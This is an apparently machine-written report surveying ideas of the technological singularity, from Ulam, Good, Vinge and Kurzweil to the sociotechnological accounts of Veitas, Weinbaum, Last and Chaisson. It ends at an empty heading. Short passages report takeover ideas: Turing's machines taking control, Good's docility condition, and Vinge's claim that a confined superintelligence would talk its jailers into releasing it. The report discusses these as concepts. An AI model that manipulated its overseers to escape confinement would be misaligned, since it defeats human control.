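# The Technological Singularity as a Transition Beyond the Human: The Sociotechnological Account

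## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change transforms or ends human life as we know it, and beyond which, on most accounts, prediction fails. Writers usually expect it to come with an intelligence greater than human intelligence, which could be a machine, a person with an enhanced brain, or some mixture of the two. In a sociotechnological account, the change instead occurs in the whole network formed by people, their organisations and their technologies, and could produce beings who are no longer human.

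The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in the equations. An event horizon surrounds that centre, and no light escapes from inside it. The metaphor therefore suggests both runaway growth and a limit on what can be seen, and people who talk about "the singularity" often mean only one of these.

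### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

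That sentence is the only record of the remark. It is Ulam's paraphrase, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science altogether. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Nobody can now tell whether the two mathematicians meant it that precisely.

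The idea of superhuman intelligence arose separately. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would before long outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In an early version (Good, 1962), engineers start with a machine whose potential intelligence matches a small lizard's. For many times the money, they could probably match a baby's, and for slightly more, a baby Newton's. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

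The version usually cited appeared three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper's abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

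A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task must, by definition, surpass them at designing machines. But it does not follow that each new generation will be as easy to improve as the last, and without some such assumption the "explosion" could be a short series of shrinking steps. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, notes that people now often use "singularity" to mean Good's explosion, which is quite different from what Ulam reported.

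Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas. In a paper for a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, announced that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He listed four ways it could happen:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
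- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speed would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals. Vinge explicitly called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, which by itself would bring only a glut of technical riches.

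Vinge thought that if the singularity is possible, no one could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a ban merely lets somebody else get there first. He also didn't trust confinement, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers will sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happens to open the door. Rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. Vinge called greater speed alone weak superhumanity. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand subjective years might never reach one human insight, and strong superhumanity would differ from the human mind in kind, as ours differs from the dog's.

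He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer. This means raising human intelligence with drugs, genetics, implants or close coupling with computers. He thought it was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. But he ended up unsure about its safety, because amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite" with the instincts of a species that evolved to fight.

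In Vinge's essay, the "end of the human era" covers outcomes ranging from physical extinction to humans becoming their own successors. He saw a difficulty even in the best of these outcomes, because minds that can copy, merge and share parts of themselves over very fast connections are no longer separate selves in any familiar sense. He also wrote that if he were wrong and the singularity never came, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work. No superhuman intelligence would emerge, and people would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

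Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution, first biological and then technological, inherently speeds up. He predicts that people will merge with their technology and that most of their thinking will eventually run on something other than neurons.

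Kurzweil uses the 1/x picture, but he writes that growth rates stay finite throughout and that there is no mathematical rupture, only a change that looks like one to humans without enhancement. He also insists that the resulting world is "still human", because he considers the urge to exceed limits the defining trait of the species. Vinge, who had much the same technologies in mind, had called that world post-human.

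### Three claims that share the name

By the 2000s, people used "singularity" to mean several different things. This annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a short 2007 essay for the institute, he distinguished three schools of thought and attributed a modest claim and a strong claim to each.

The *accelerating change* school, associated with Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, the view is that this acceleration follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

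The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits.

The *event horizon* view is Vinge's. It holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything we know. The strong form adds that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. In the same way, you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

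The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a prediction for 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with this one, because progress should depart from the old trend once faster minds are doing the research.

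Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. Falling computer prices are relevant to acceleration but hardly relevant to whether a mind can redesign itself. The unpredictability claim also looks weaker than its chess example suggests, because it is possible to know something about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, quite safely, who will win.

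### Event or period, machine or posthuman

Amnon Eden, who had organised conference sessions on the singularity from 2009 and co-edited a volume of essays on it, came to suspect that critics and defenders were often not discussing the same thing. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) lists disagreements about the singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, whether it is an event or a period, and whether the superintelligence that emerges is a machine or a posthuman. Accounts of its duration range from a few hours to several decades. The disagreement continued in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" while describing a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point.

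Eden nevertheless thinks that all careful accounts share three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The list is useful, but several of the founding texts don't fit it well. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superintelligence. Kurzweil thinks the change is discontinuous only from a human perspective. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but argues that the next step need not be more important on a cosmic scale than earlier leaps in complexity.

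Eden also proposes asking, each time, which singularity a speaker means. In one scenario, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, humans merge with technology and their descendants escape disease and ageing. Eden describes the machine scenario as often dystopian and the merger as usually utopian, and he blames much of the public confusion on mixing them up. This contrast seems a fair description of how people write about the singularity, but it is a less reliable guide to the risks, because Vinge had considered amplified humans and found them frightening too.

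### Transhuman and posthuman

A transhuman is a human whose capacities technology has extended but who is still recognisably human. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or from their technology and is no longer human. Authors differ on when a being stops being human. Transhumanists usually define a posthuman as a being whose basic abilities exceed ours by so much that it is no longer clearly human by our present standards. The philosopher David Roden's criterion is independence from the Wide Human, his term for the planet-wide network of humans and everything that depends on it and contributes to it.

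Three movements use this vocabulary, with different aims. Transhumanism aims to improve human beings. In *The future never dies*, Krüger (2024) traces it to California in the 1960s. Its goals are mostly practical, such as longer lives, smart drugs, prosthetics, and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Technological posthumanism, which Krüger dates from the mid-1980s, expects machines to succeed humans as the agents of evolution. Its central authors include the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and Kurzweil, who generally soften this prospect by promising people immortality inside computers. Placing Kurzweil in this group is debatable, since he calls the outcome a merger and says the result remains human.

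Critical posthumanism, which comes from philosophy and cultural theory, questions the idea of "the human" as a rational, self-governing individual with a fixed nature. Its best-known texts include Donna Haraway's cyborg manifesto (1985) and N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). In this tradition, people can already be posthuman, because the word describes a way of understanding oneself rather than a new species. Hayles objects to treating the body as just a container for information, so she disagrees with those who hope to move a mind into a computer.

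### What makes an account sociotechnological

A sociotechnological account of the singularity locates the change in the network of people and technology rather than in a lone machine. The term comes from Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum. In *A World of Views* (2014), they describe society as a highly connected network of agents that regulates and organises itself somewhat as a living thing does. An agent is anything with a degree of autonomy, intentionality and identity, so a person counts, and a self-driving car, a company or a city might too. They argue that interaction among agents shapes the whole much more than the make-up of any one agent does. On this view, it matters much less whether the first superintelligence will be a machine or an enhanced human.

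Veitas and Weinbaum also treat the singularity as a process rather than an event. In their account, intelligence is escaping the constraints of biology, a process that began with toolmaking about 2.5 million years ago. They call this an intelligence *expansion*, a term meant to cover gradual growth as well as Good's sudden kind. Biological bodies need not disappear, but technology comes to shape them more than natural selection does. Veitas and Weinbaum grant that people who lived through the Scientific Revolution, or who frequented the library of Alexandria, may have felt something similar. Because the process is so old, they need an argument beyond this definition to show that its present stage is a change of kind and to support their belief that it may be the most significant transition in human history.

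The shift of focus can also change conclusions about machines, because it can reveal dangers that examining the machine alone would miss. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have already solved the technical problem of giving machines the goals they intend. The machines work for firms in a barely regulated market, where the firms that retain the most earnings grow and outcompete the rest. Selection among firms then creates a drive to maximise growth, regardless of what programmers intended, and the result could still be disastrous for people, including owners of capital.

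In this report, the label covers Roden as well as Veitas and Weinbaum. It also covers Francis Heylighen and Cadell Last, who write about a global brain (the intelligence they attribute to the worldwide network of people and computers). These authors reason similarly about networks and what may emerge from them, but they do not form a school. Heylighen and Last ask how people and machines might integrate into something larger, while Roden asks how something might leave the human network altogether.

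## How tools and intelligence drive each other

People use tools to understand and alter their surroundings. These changes create new problems, and solving them gives people more knowledge and better tools. Veitas and Weinbaum base most of *A World of Views* on this loop, including their warning that society is becoming unstable and their proposal for how it might cope.

### Why interactions come first

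The loop runs in what Veitas and Weinbaum call the sociotechnological system. Their *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) includes in this system human individuals, all their artefacts (including institutions, theories, worldviews and culture), and the whole biosphere as the niche in which all this exists.

They put interactions ahead of the agents' own traits because most of what an agent has to deal with is other agents. In a stock market, whether a move is clever depends on what the other traders do, and each move changes the situation for everybody. Intelligence is usually defined as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which starts with an agent that already has goals and a clear boundary. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) go further and argue that goals and boundaries themselves form during interaction. If so, an agent's traits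 are partly a product of the network.

Some evidence for this comes from small groups. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) cites work by Woolley and colleagues, who found that a group's collective intelligence had almost no correlation with its members' average IQ. It depended on how equally people took turns to speak and how well they read one another. But people differ fairly little in ability compared with the gap that singularity writers imagine, so the finding may not apply to a group in which one member thinks a million times faster. *Cognitive Development of the Web* makes the weaker claim that traits and interactions both shape the system, which seems easier to defend.

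### The loop, and what farming did

For Veitas and Weinbaum, an intelligent agent builds models of its environment and acts on them. Natural selection favours organisms with better models, and a nervous system can revise a model much faster than genes can. Technology continues this trend:

1. Tools, which for them include language and science, improve people's models of their surroundings.
2. With better models, people can picture a state of affairs that doesn't exist yet and intervene more effectively to bring it about.
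3. The intervention changes the surroundings (biologists call this niche construction), and problems appear that the old models don't cover.
4. People who model the new problems well have an advantage, so knowledge grows and the loop starts again.

Farming is the paper's worked example. Even a very basic knowledge of how to raise plants and animals let people settle and gave them a steadier food supply than hunting and gathering. As settlements grew, the inhabitants had to store goods, forecast the weather and get rid of waste. Some specialised in these problems, and what they learned allowed settlements to grow further, until dividing labour and trading with strangers became problems too.

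Veitas and Weinbaum add that better nutrition helped make people smarter, but this claim doesn't hold up well. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, describe how farming increased the supply of food energy while diets became less varied and settled populations faced new infections. Signs of health in skeletons generally got worse. Populations still grew, mainly because women had children at shorter intervals. Wells and Stock hypothesize that the body has a limited energy budget, and that farming shifted it towards reproduction and fighting disease, at the expense of growth and upkeep. There were exceptions, such as the area around Lake Titicaca in the Andes, where diets stayed much the same for some four thousand years across the change to farming, according to *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship*.

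The loop also requires the new environment to change people in turn, and ancient DNA suggests that it did. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had very probably made a variant more or less common over the last ten thousand years. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Combinations of variants associated today with higher intelligence-test scores also became more common, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. But nobody knows what those variants did for people without schools or writing, and they overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes.

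So people changed their environment, which in turn changed them. But selection favours whatever helps people survive and reproduce in the new conditions, and a better immune system may help more than a better model of the world.

### A process as old as stone tools

The loop needs little more than tools and minds that learn from using them, so Veitas and Weinbaum can trace intelligence's move beyond biology back to the first toolmakers. They prefer to discuss this process rather than the singularity, a word they find too vague. They also think it hopeless to imagine a mind a thousand times more intelligent than ours, but anybody can study the process that seems to be leading to one.

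Their "intelligence expansion" allows for Good's intelligence explosion, but in it the whole system, rather than a line of machines, gets better at making sense of itself and its surroundings.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single self-improving mind almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came when minds combined into new social units (a kind of metasystem transition). A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, but the system as a whole worked. They also report that AI reasoning models start to produce internal debates between different points of view when training rewards only correct answers, and that encouraging such debate makes the models more accurate. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but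 weaker evidence against a single mind, because the whole debate takes place inside one model.

The 2.5-million-year date is probably too late, though this doesn't weaken the account. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the oldest known stone tools to about 3.3 million years ago. Key also describes loops much like the one Veitas and Weinbaum have in mind. For example, tools may have given early humans richer food, which fed a larger brain, which in turn made more complex foraging possible. Key admits that several of these loops are conjecture and that it is often hard to tell whether the anatomy or the tool came first.

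The trouble is how little happened for most of that time. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes how Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools of different ages:

| Years ago | Steps per tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

The earliest range is no higher than what chimpanzees, untrained modern people and random flaking can produce. Repeated forgetting doesn't seem to explain the early part of the delay. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the African record of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread tool type, that was long enough to suggest people had lost the skill. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in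 the Turkana Basin* reports that toolmaking at one Kenyan site stayed much the same for about 300,000 years while the climate and landscape changed.

If tools and intelligence had been driving each other in a loop since the first tools, some acceleration should be visible well before 600,000 years ago. Brains did grow during this period, so perhaps the loop affected bodies first, but in that case intelligence was still growing almost entirely through biology. It seems more likely that the loop started long after toolmaking did. Knowledge accumulates only if each generation adds more than it loses, and people may have needed a very long time to become good enough at teaching and copying.

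### When change outruns understanding

People can also change their surroundings faster than they learn to model them. Veitas and Weinbaum think this is happening now and that governments increasingly base policy on outdated models of the world. They see technology as amplification, or doing more with less, which amplifies mistakes too.

Dense connections make this worse, because a local disease outbreak or computer virus can spread worldwide before anybody understands it. Beliefs also feed back into events. If a share price dips at random, some traders expect it to fall further and sell, which lowers it further. Every agent that responds to new information produces more information for the others, until events arrive faster than the system can process them.

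Sampling can fail as well. Measuring a thousand people gives you a good idea of how tall the tallest person on Earth might be, but asking them about their wealth tells you almost nothing about the richest. This is because wealth at the top roughly follows a power law, meaning that the share of people with more than *x* shrinks in proportion to *x* raised to some negative power, much more slowly than it does for height. A modest sample still gives a decent estimate of the median, so Veitas and Weinbaum go too far when they conclude that no sample of such a population is large enough to be useful. But somebody preparing for the worst pandemic or market crash needs to know about the extremes.

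They expect tighter control, the obvious response, to backfire, just as protecting an injured limb for too long stiffens it and makes it easier to injure again. They think society will either collapse in a cascade of disasters, control progress by force, or reorganise itself to benefit from surprises. They illustrate the gap between change and understanding with examples like the stock market but don't measure it, so it is hard to say whether it is growing, or how fast.

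### Many worldviews and no centre

Their remedy draws on antifragility, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the ability to gain from disorder. They argue that life is antifragile because evolution works through a huge number of small experiments. Most fail and do little harm, and the few that succeed spread.

A society could do the same with worldviews, the ways people or groups see the world and decide what matters in it. Veitas and Weinbaum want many worldviews. These should be modular, so that a community can replace one part without rebuilding the rest, and open, so that communities can learn even from rivals. Under what they call distributed social governance, people would form coalitions around shared purposes and dissolve them once the purpose is gone. Voluntary, overlapping groups would replace nation states, and someone who wants a mission to Mars would join the project and help pay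 for it. Their model is open-source software. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it was running about half of the world's internet servers.

This works only while failures do little harm. A failed web server does little damage, but a failed experiment with a lethal pathogen could kill millions, and Veitas and Weinbaum warn that a person with modest means could develop one. They hope that boundaries between communities will contain failures, which is hard to reconcile with their description of a world where local disturbances spread everywhere. Somebody would have to stop the dangerous experiments, including those of groups that never agreed to any rules. The common platform they want, which would keep the system running and protect the conditions of abundance, sounds a lot like a government.

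They later moved somewhat closer to this objection. Veitas and Weinbaum (2016), in *Living Cognitive Society*, describe society as "viscous", a mixture of fluid networks and temporary hierarchies, and leave distributed governance for future research. Evans and colleagues keep governments and propose that public and private AI systems check one another within institutions that have defined roles, like those in a courtroom. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for diverse groups of AI agents in research, but warns that diversity achieves little unless the agents work together well.

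AI might strengthen the case for hierarchy by removing a human limitation that is part of the case against central control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that human organisations find it hard to centralise because people exchange information slowly, and suggests that large groups of AI agents could gather information and plan much more centrally.

### The premise of abundance

The remedy also requires abundance. Veitas and Weinbaum expect technology to make food, energy, health care and safety practically unlimited, so that taste and values would guide people's choices more than the need to survive. They give the example of clothing, which became a way to show character and social standing once people could easily keep warm. To get started, society would need only enough abundance that aggressive competition no longer made economic or political sense.

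It isn't clear that such a point exists. The first farmers had more food energy and, according to Wells and Stock, used much of it to have more children. This evidence isn't conclusive, because birth rates in rich countries have fallen. A bigger problem is that people often compete over relative position. Even when everybody is warm, people can still compete for status, and no technology can give everybody high status. Military advantage is also relative, and so is the growth of Pueyo's firms, which have to outgrow their rivals however much everybody already has.

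Veitas and Weinbaum accept that their vision requires a deep change in human psychology, and they rely mostly on education to bring it about. Their plan is also circular, since diversity protects society for long enough to reach abundance, and abundance then produces more diversity. They regard this feedback as helpful, and it might be once it starts, but a society short of both has no obvious way to start it.

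### What would count against the account

A process that covers everything from stone flakes to computers does little to explain why anything special should happen now. Farming and AI are both instances of it, and a century in which little changed could be one too. Since "expansion" includes both slow growth and explosions, neither outcome would refute the account. Weinbaum and Veitas write that their later concept of open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly". Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who likes their work, says in *Superintelligence* that readers of the philosophical tradition behind it must give up looking for definite conclusions.

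The best reply is that the loop can run at different speeds. Natural selection has operated for billions of years, so it doesn't by itself explain a particular burst of new species. Biologists explain a burst by finding what changed, such as the opening of a new habitat. The loop might likewise speed up when people retain knowledge better or when more of them share it. The jump in toolmaking about 600,000 years ago fits this reading. A jump in the present would need its own cause, and machines that do some of the modelling are a plausible one. But Veitas and Weinbaum never say what sets the loop's speed, so this reply is closer to a theory someone could build from their work than to the one they wrote.

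"The Technological Singularity as a Transition Beyond the Human: The Sociotechnological Account" makes some claims specific enough to be wrong. It predicts that forecasts of society will get worse as society becomes more connected and changes faster, so a long run of improving economic forecasts during a period of accelerating change would count against the paper. So would hierarchies that repeatedly came through shocks better than loose networks did. If one machine, with hardly any contact with the rest of the world, improved itself until it could outthink everybody else combined, that would seriously undermine the paper's claim about interactions. The result could still be called an intelligence expansion, but the network would not have driven it.

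## How a new level of organisation could emerge

The loop between tools and intelligence might explain why change speeds up, but faster change of a familiar kind need not end the human era. People who expect a transition beyond the human usually also claim that the sociotechnological system is about to change in kind. Their main evidence is that this has happened before, when single cells gave rise to animals and when scattered bands of hunters eventually gave rise to states. In both cases, the new whole could do things that separate cells or bands could not have done in any number.

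### Control over parts that used to be separate

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, called the emergence of a new level of organisation a metasystem transition. *The Metasystem Transition*, an entry he wrote with Cliff Joslyn for Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it as the creation of a new system, S′, from copies of any system S, possibly with variations. S′ also includes a mechanism that controls the copies' behaviour and production. S′ is then a metasystem in relation to S.

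The standard example is the multicellular organism. A free-living cell divides, and its descendants stay together. At first the only "control" is whatever holds them in place. Later the cells specialise and form tissues and organs, and hormones and nerves come to regulate the whole.

Numbers alone don't produce this. A pond with twice as many amoebas is still a pond of amoebas. A metasystem transition adds a new activity, which consists of controlling the old one:

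control of A = A′

Turchin and Joslyn describe the evolution of thought as a series of levels, each controlling the one before. Movement is the control of position, a simple reflex is the control of movement, and so on up to human thinking, which is the control of association, and culture, which is the control of human thinking. They also find transitions in computing. A mechanical calculator does arithmetic. In a computer with a stored program, the program controls which arithmetic the machine does, and a Fortran compiler in turn produces the program.

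The computing examples show how broad the definition is. An army formed from conscripts qualifies, and Turchin and Joslyn even allow a transition that involves a single subsystem and no copying. So anyone who shows that the Internet, for example, is producing a metasystem transition must still show that the transition is closer to the emergence of the first animals than to that of the first Fortran compiler.

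Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, describes a second route, symbiosis, in which different, initially independent components join, rather than copies of one component. A union of people and machines would presumably take this route. Sharov adds that success on either route depends on whether cooperation between the parts is evolutionarily stable.

### Three transitions in human history

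Cadell Last, then at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, applied Turchin's idea to human history in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015). Last argues that human organisation has moved to a higher level three times. Each time, people gained control of a new energy source with the help of a new medium for handling information.

| Level of organisation | Energy source | Information medium | Typical or largest size | Time the transition took |
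|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | 100 to 250 people | Hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Domesticated plants and animals | Writing | From 1,000 people to 100 million | Thousands of years |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing press | Up to 1.5 billion | Centuries |
| A possible global level | Solar power and other renewables, perhaps nuclear fusion | Internet | 8 to 12 billion | Possibly this century |

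The medium and the energy source reinforce each other. Printing spread the scientific and technical knowledge needed to exploit coal and oil, and their energy then freed more people to read and add to that knowledge. At each level the new controls also reach further and act faster. A band controlled a region, while a modern state can control much of a continent. Even the step to bands was larger than it looks, because our closest ape relatives live in groups of about fifty at most.

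Last thinks the Internet and renewable energy might form the next pair. Nation-states would then become parts of something larger, as tribes once became parts of kingdoms. He admits he has more questions than answers about what would control this larger system. His candidates include a body like the United Nations, closer cooperation between states on the model of the European Union, and a new kind of structure built on artificial and collective intelligence. He also lists fragmentation into stronger local governments, which would hardly be a higher level. The theory therefore gives little guidance on what would do the controlling, where guidance would be most useful.

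The pairs in the table also match less closely than they appear to. Last writes that a new medium has always come before the new energy source became stable, but this depends heavily on what counts as "stable". He dates the first farming to about 11,000 years ago. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) places the appearance of writing alongside the first Mesopotamian cities, between roughly 5,800 and 4,400 years ago. By then, farming had fed people for thousands of years. The Anatolian town of Çatalhöyük had at least 3,500 inhabitants about 8,600 years ago.

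Last can reply that kingdoms needed writing even if farms did not. This is more plausible, since the earliest written records are mostly administrative and tax lists. But one of his own examples of a vast agricultural empire is the Inca, who kept their accounts on knotted cords. Printing is also a problem for his account. East Asia had it by 713 and movable type by 1041, centuries before Gutenberg, yet industrialisation began in England. Nobody can date spoken language directly, so Last relies on models that infer its date from the size of brains and groups. Better ways of handling information probably helped people form larger societies, but the evidence doesn't show that each level required its own medium.

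### Cosmic history as a chain of transitions

In *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations*, Last (2015) divided the past into physical, biological and cultural eras and reinterpreted the singularity within that scheme. By 2018 he was describing the whole history of the universe as a series of qualitative transitions, with a global technological singularity possibly the next.

In this later account, a system becomes more complex when its parts become both more different from one another and more connected. The early universe was nearly uniform. Once galaxies had formed, it contained stars and a growing variety of chemical elements, and things could happen that had been impossible before. Last sees both changes in society, where people belong to ever larger groups while becoming more distinct as individuals.

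He discusses two analogies that singularity writers often use. The first is the origin of life, when chemistry gave rise to cells, and the second is the step from great apes to human tribes with language and self-consciousness. Each produced something with no earlier counterpart. Life brought descendants that could adapt, and language made it possible to tell someone about a drought that had happened before either person was born. The argument is that if the universe has produced real novelty twice, nobody should rule out a third time merely because it would be unprecedented.

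Last distinguishes three pathways to the next transition:

- In the artificial intelligence scenario, superintelligent and perhaps conscious technological systems replace humans.
- In the intelligence amplification scenario, humans transform themselves with technology and become transhuman or posthuman.
- In the combined scenario, both processes occur and affect each other in complicated ways.

Last also holds that people cannot conceive of what would follow the transition. It could bring new forms of perception, thought and communication, possibly in geometries with more than the three spatial dimensions humans experience. An ape without language cannot imagine a parliament, and people may now be similarly limited. He adds that no coherent scientific model describes what an embodied superintelligence would be like or what it would do. Existing predictions extrapolate from growth in computing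 power, which is little help in predicting what anybody would use the computing for.

This seems too strong. Mathematicians reason about spaces of many dimensions that they cannot picture, so being unable to imagine something doesn't necessarily prevent us from knowing about it. The claim also fits badly with Last's earlier paper, which describes the next level in concrete detail, including its population and power supply. If the next level really is inconceivable, nobody can say that it resembles the origin of life or of language except in being new. Such a limited analogy can show that a transition is possible, but not that one is coming.

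The later account also describes direction in a troubling way. Last proposes that ordered things move towards "attractors", end states that exist as possibilities before anything reaches them. His examples include a cloud of gas that becomes a star, a seed that becomes a tree, and tribes that become a global civilisation. Comparing tribes to a seed makes a global civilisation look predetermined. But a seed grows into a tree because it carries genes from a long line of trees, and tribes have no ancestors that became a global civilisation and passed on the instructions.

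Last has a partial defence, since he locates much of the pull in human ideals. People imagine a better state of affairs, try to bring it about, and sometimes succeed. That is a real kind of purpose, and there is nothing mystical about it. It gives a reason to expect people to keep trying for things like immortality or world unity, though not a reason to expect the universe to cooperate. (Comparisons between such hopes and religious ones are a subject of their own.)

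### One milestone among many

Eric Chaisson, the physicist who doubts that the next step will matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier ones, also tells a single story from the Big Bang to computers. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, including the formation of stars, the origin of life and the birth of language. He thinks a technological singularity is near. He finds no purpose in the sequence and thinks chance plays too large a part for anyone to predict where it leads.

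Chaisson wanted a measure of complexity that works equally well for a star and a city. He chose energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per unit of time and per unit of mass:

energy rate density = power ÷ mass

Total energy won't do, because a star has far more of it than an amoeba and is surely simpler. Dividing by mass reverses the order. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, but it has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which works out at only 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day runs at about 130 watts and weighs perhaps 70 kilograms, so the figure is nearly 2, some ten thousand times the Sun's. Converted into the same units, Chaisson's other estimates look like this:

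| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | Roughly 0.1 to 1 |
| Animals | Roughly 0.3 to 10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherer society | 3 |
| Early farming society | 10 |
| World society around 2010 | 50 |
| Most developed countries around 2010 | 200 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |

Systems that appeared later tend to score higher, and scores rose faster in the cultural era than in the biological one. Chaisson concludes that complex systems differ in degree, not in kind.

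The figures for society depend heavily on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides all the energy that humanity uses, including the fuel burned in furnaces and engines, by the mass of human bodies alone. He leaves out buildings and roads because, he says, the energy flows through a network of people. But much of it flows through machines and buildings, which weigh vastly more than the people. If he had counted them, society would score below a single human body.

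The measure also gives odd results for things people do. By Chaisson's figures, cutting down a tree takes more power per kilogram of body than playing the violin, and riding a bicycle takes about four times as much. He treats these differences as signs of the tasks' complexity. The physicist Theodore Modis, in a commentary printed with the chapter, calls the measure the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity rigorously. But he doubts that anybody will accept the bicycle result, or that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal.

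A deeper problem is that any measure with a single scale turns every difference into a difference of degree. A thermometer shows only a small difference between water at 99 degrees Celsius and water at 100, but at normal pressure one stays liquid and the other boils. Language could likewise be a change of kind even if energy rate density rose quite smoothly through its origin. So the numbers can't settle the disagreement between Chaisson and Last, although they make it harder to claim that the present is exempt from ordinary physics.

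This objection does not refute Chaisson's claim about importance, but the claim is less comforting than it may sound, because an event that is routine for the universe can still end the species living through it. Chaisson grants that the coming milestone may be central, and even threatening, to beings on Earth. He points out that earlier milestones often ended in coexistence, as when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit, and hopes that humans and machines will coexist too. But he also writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers.

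### What past transitions can tell us about the next one

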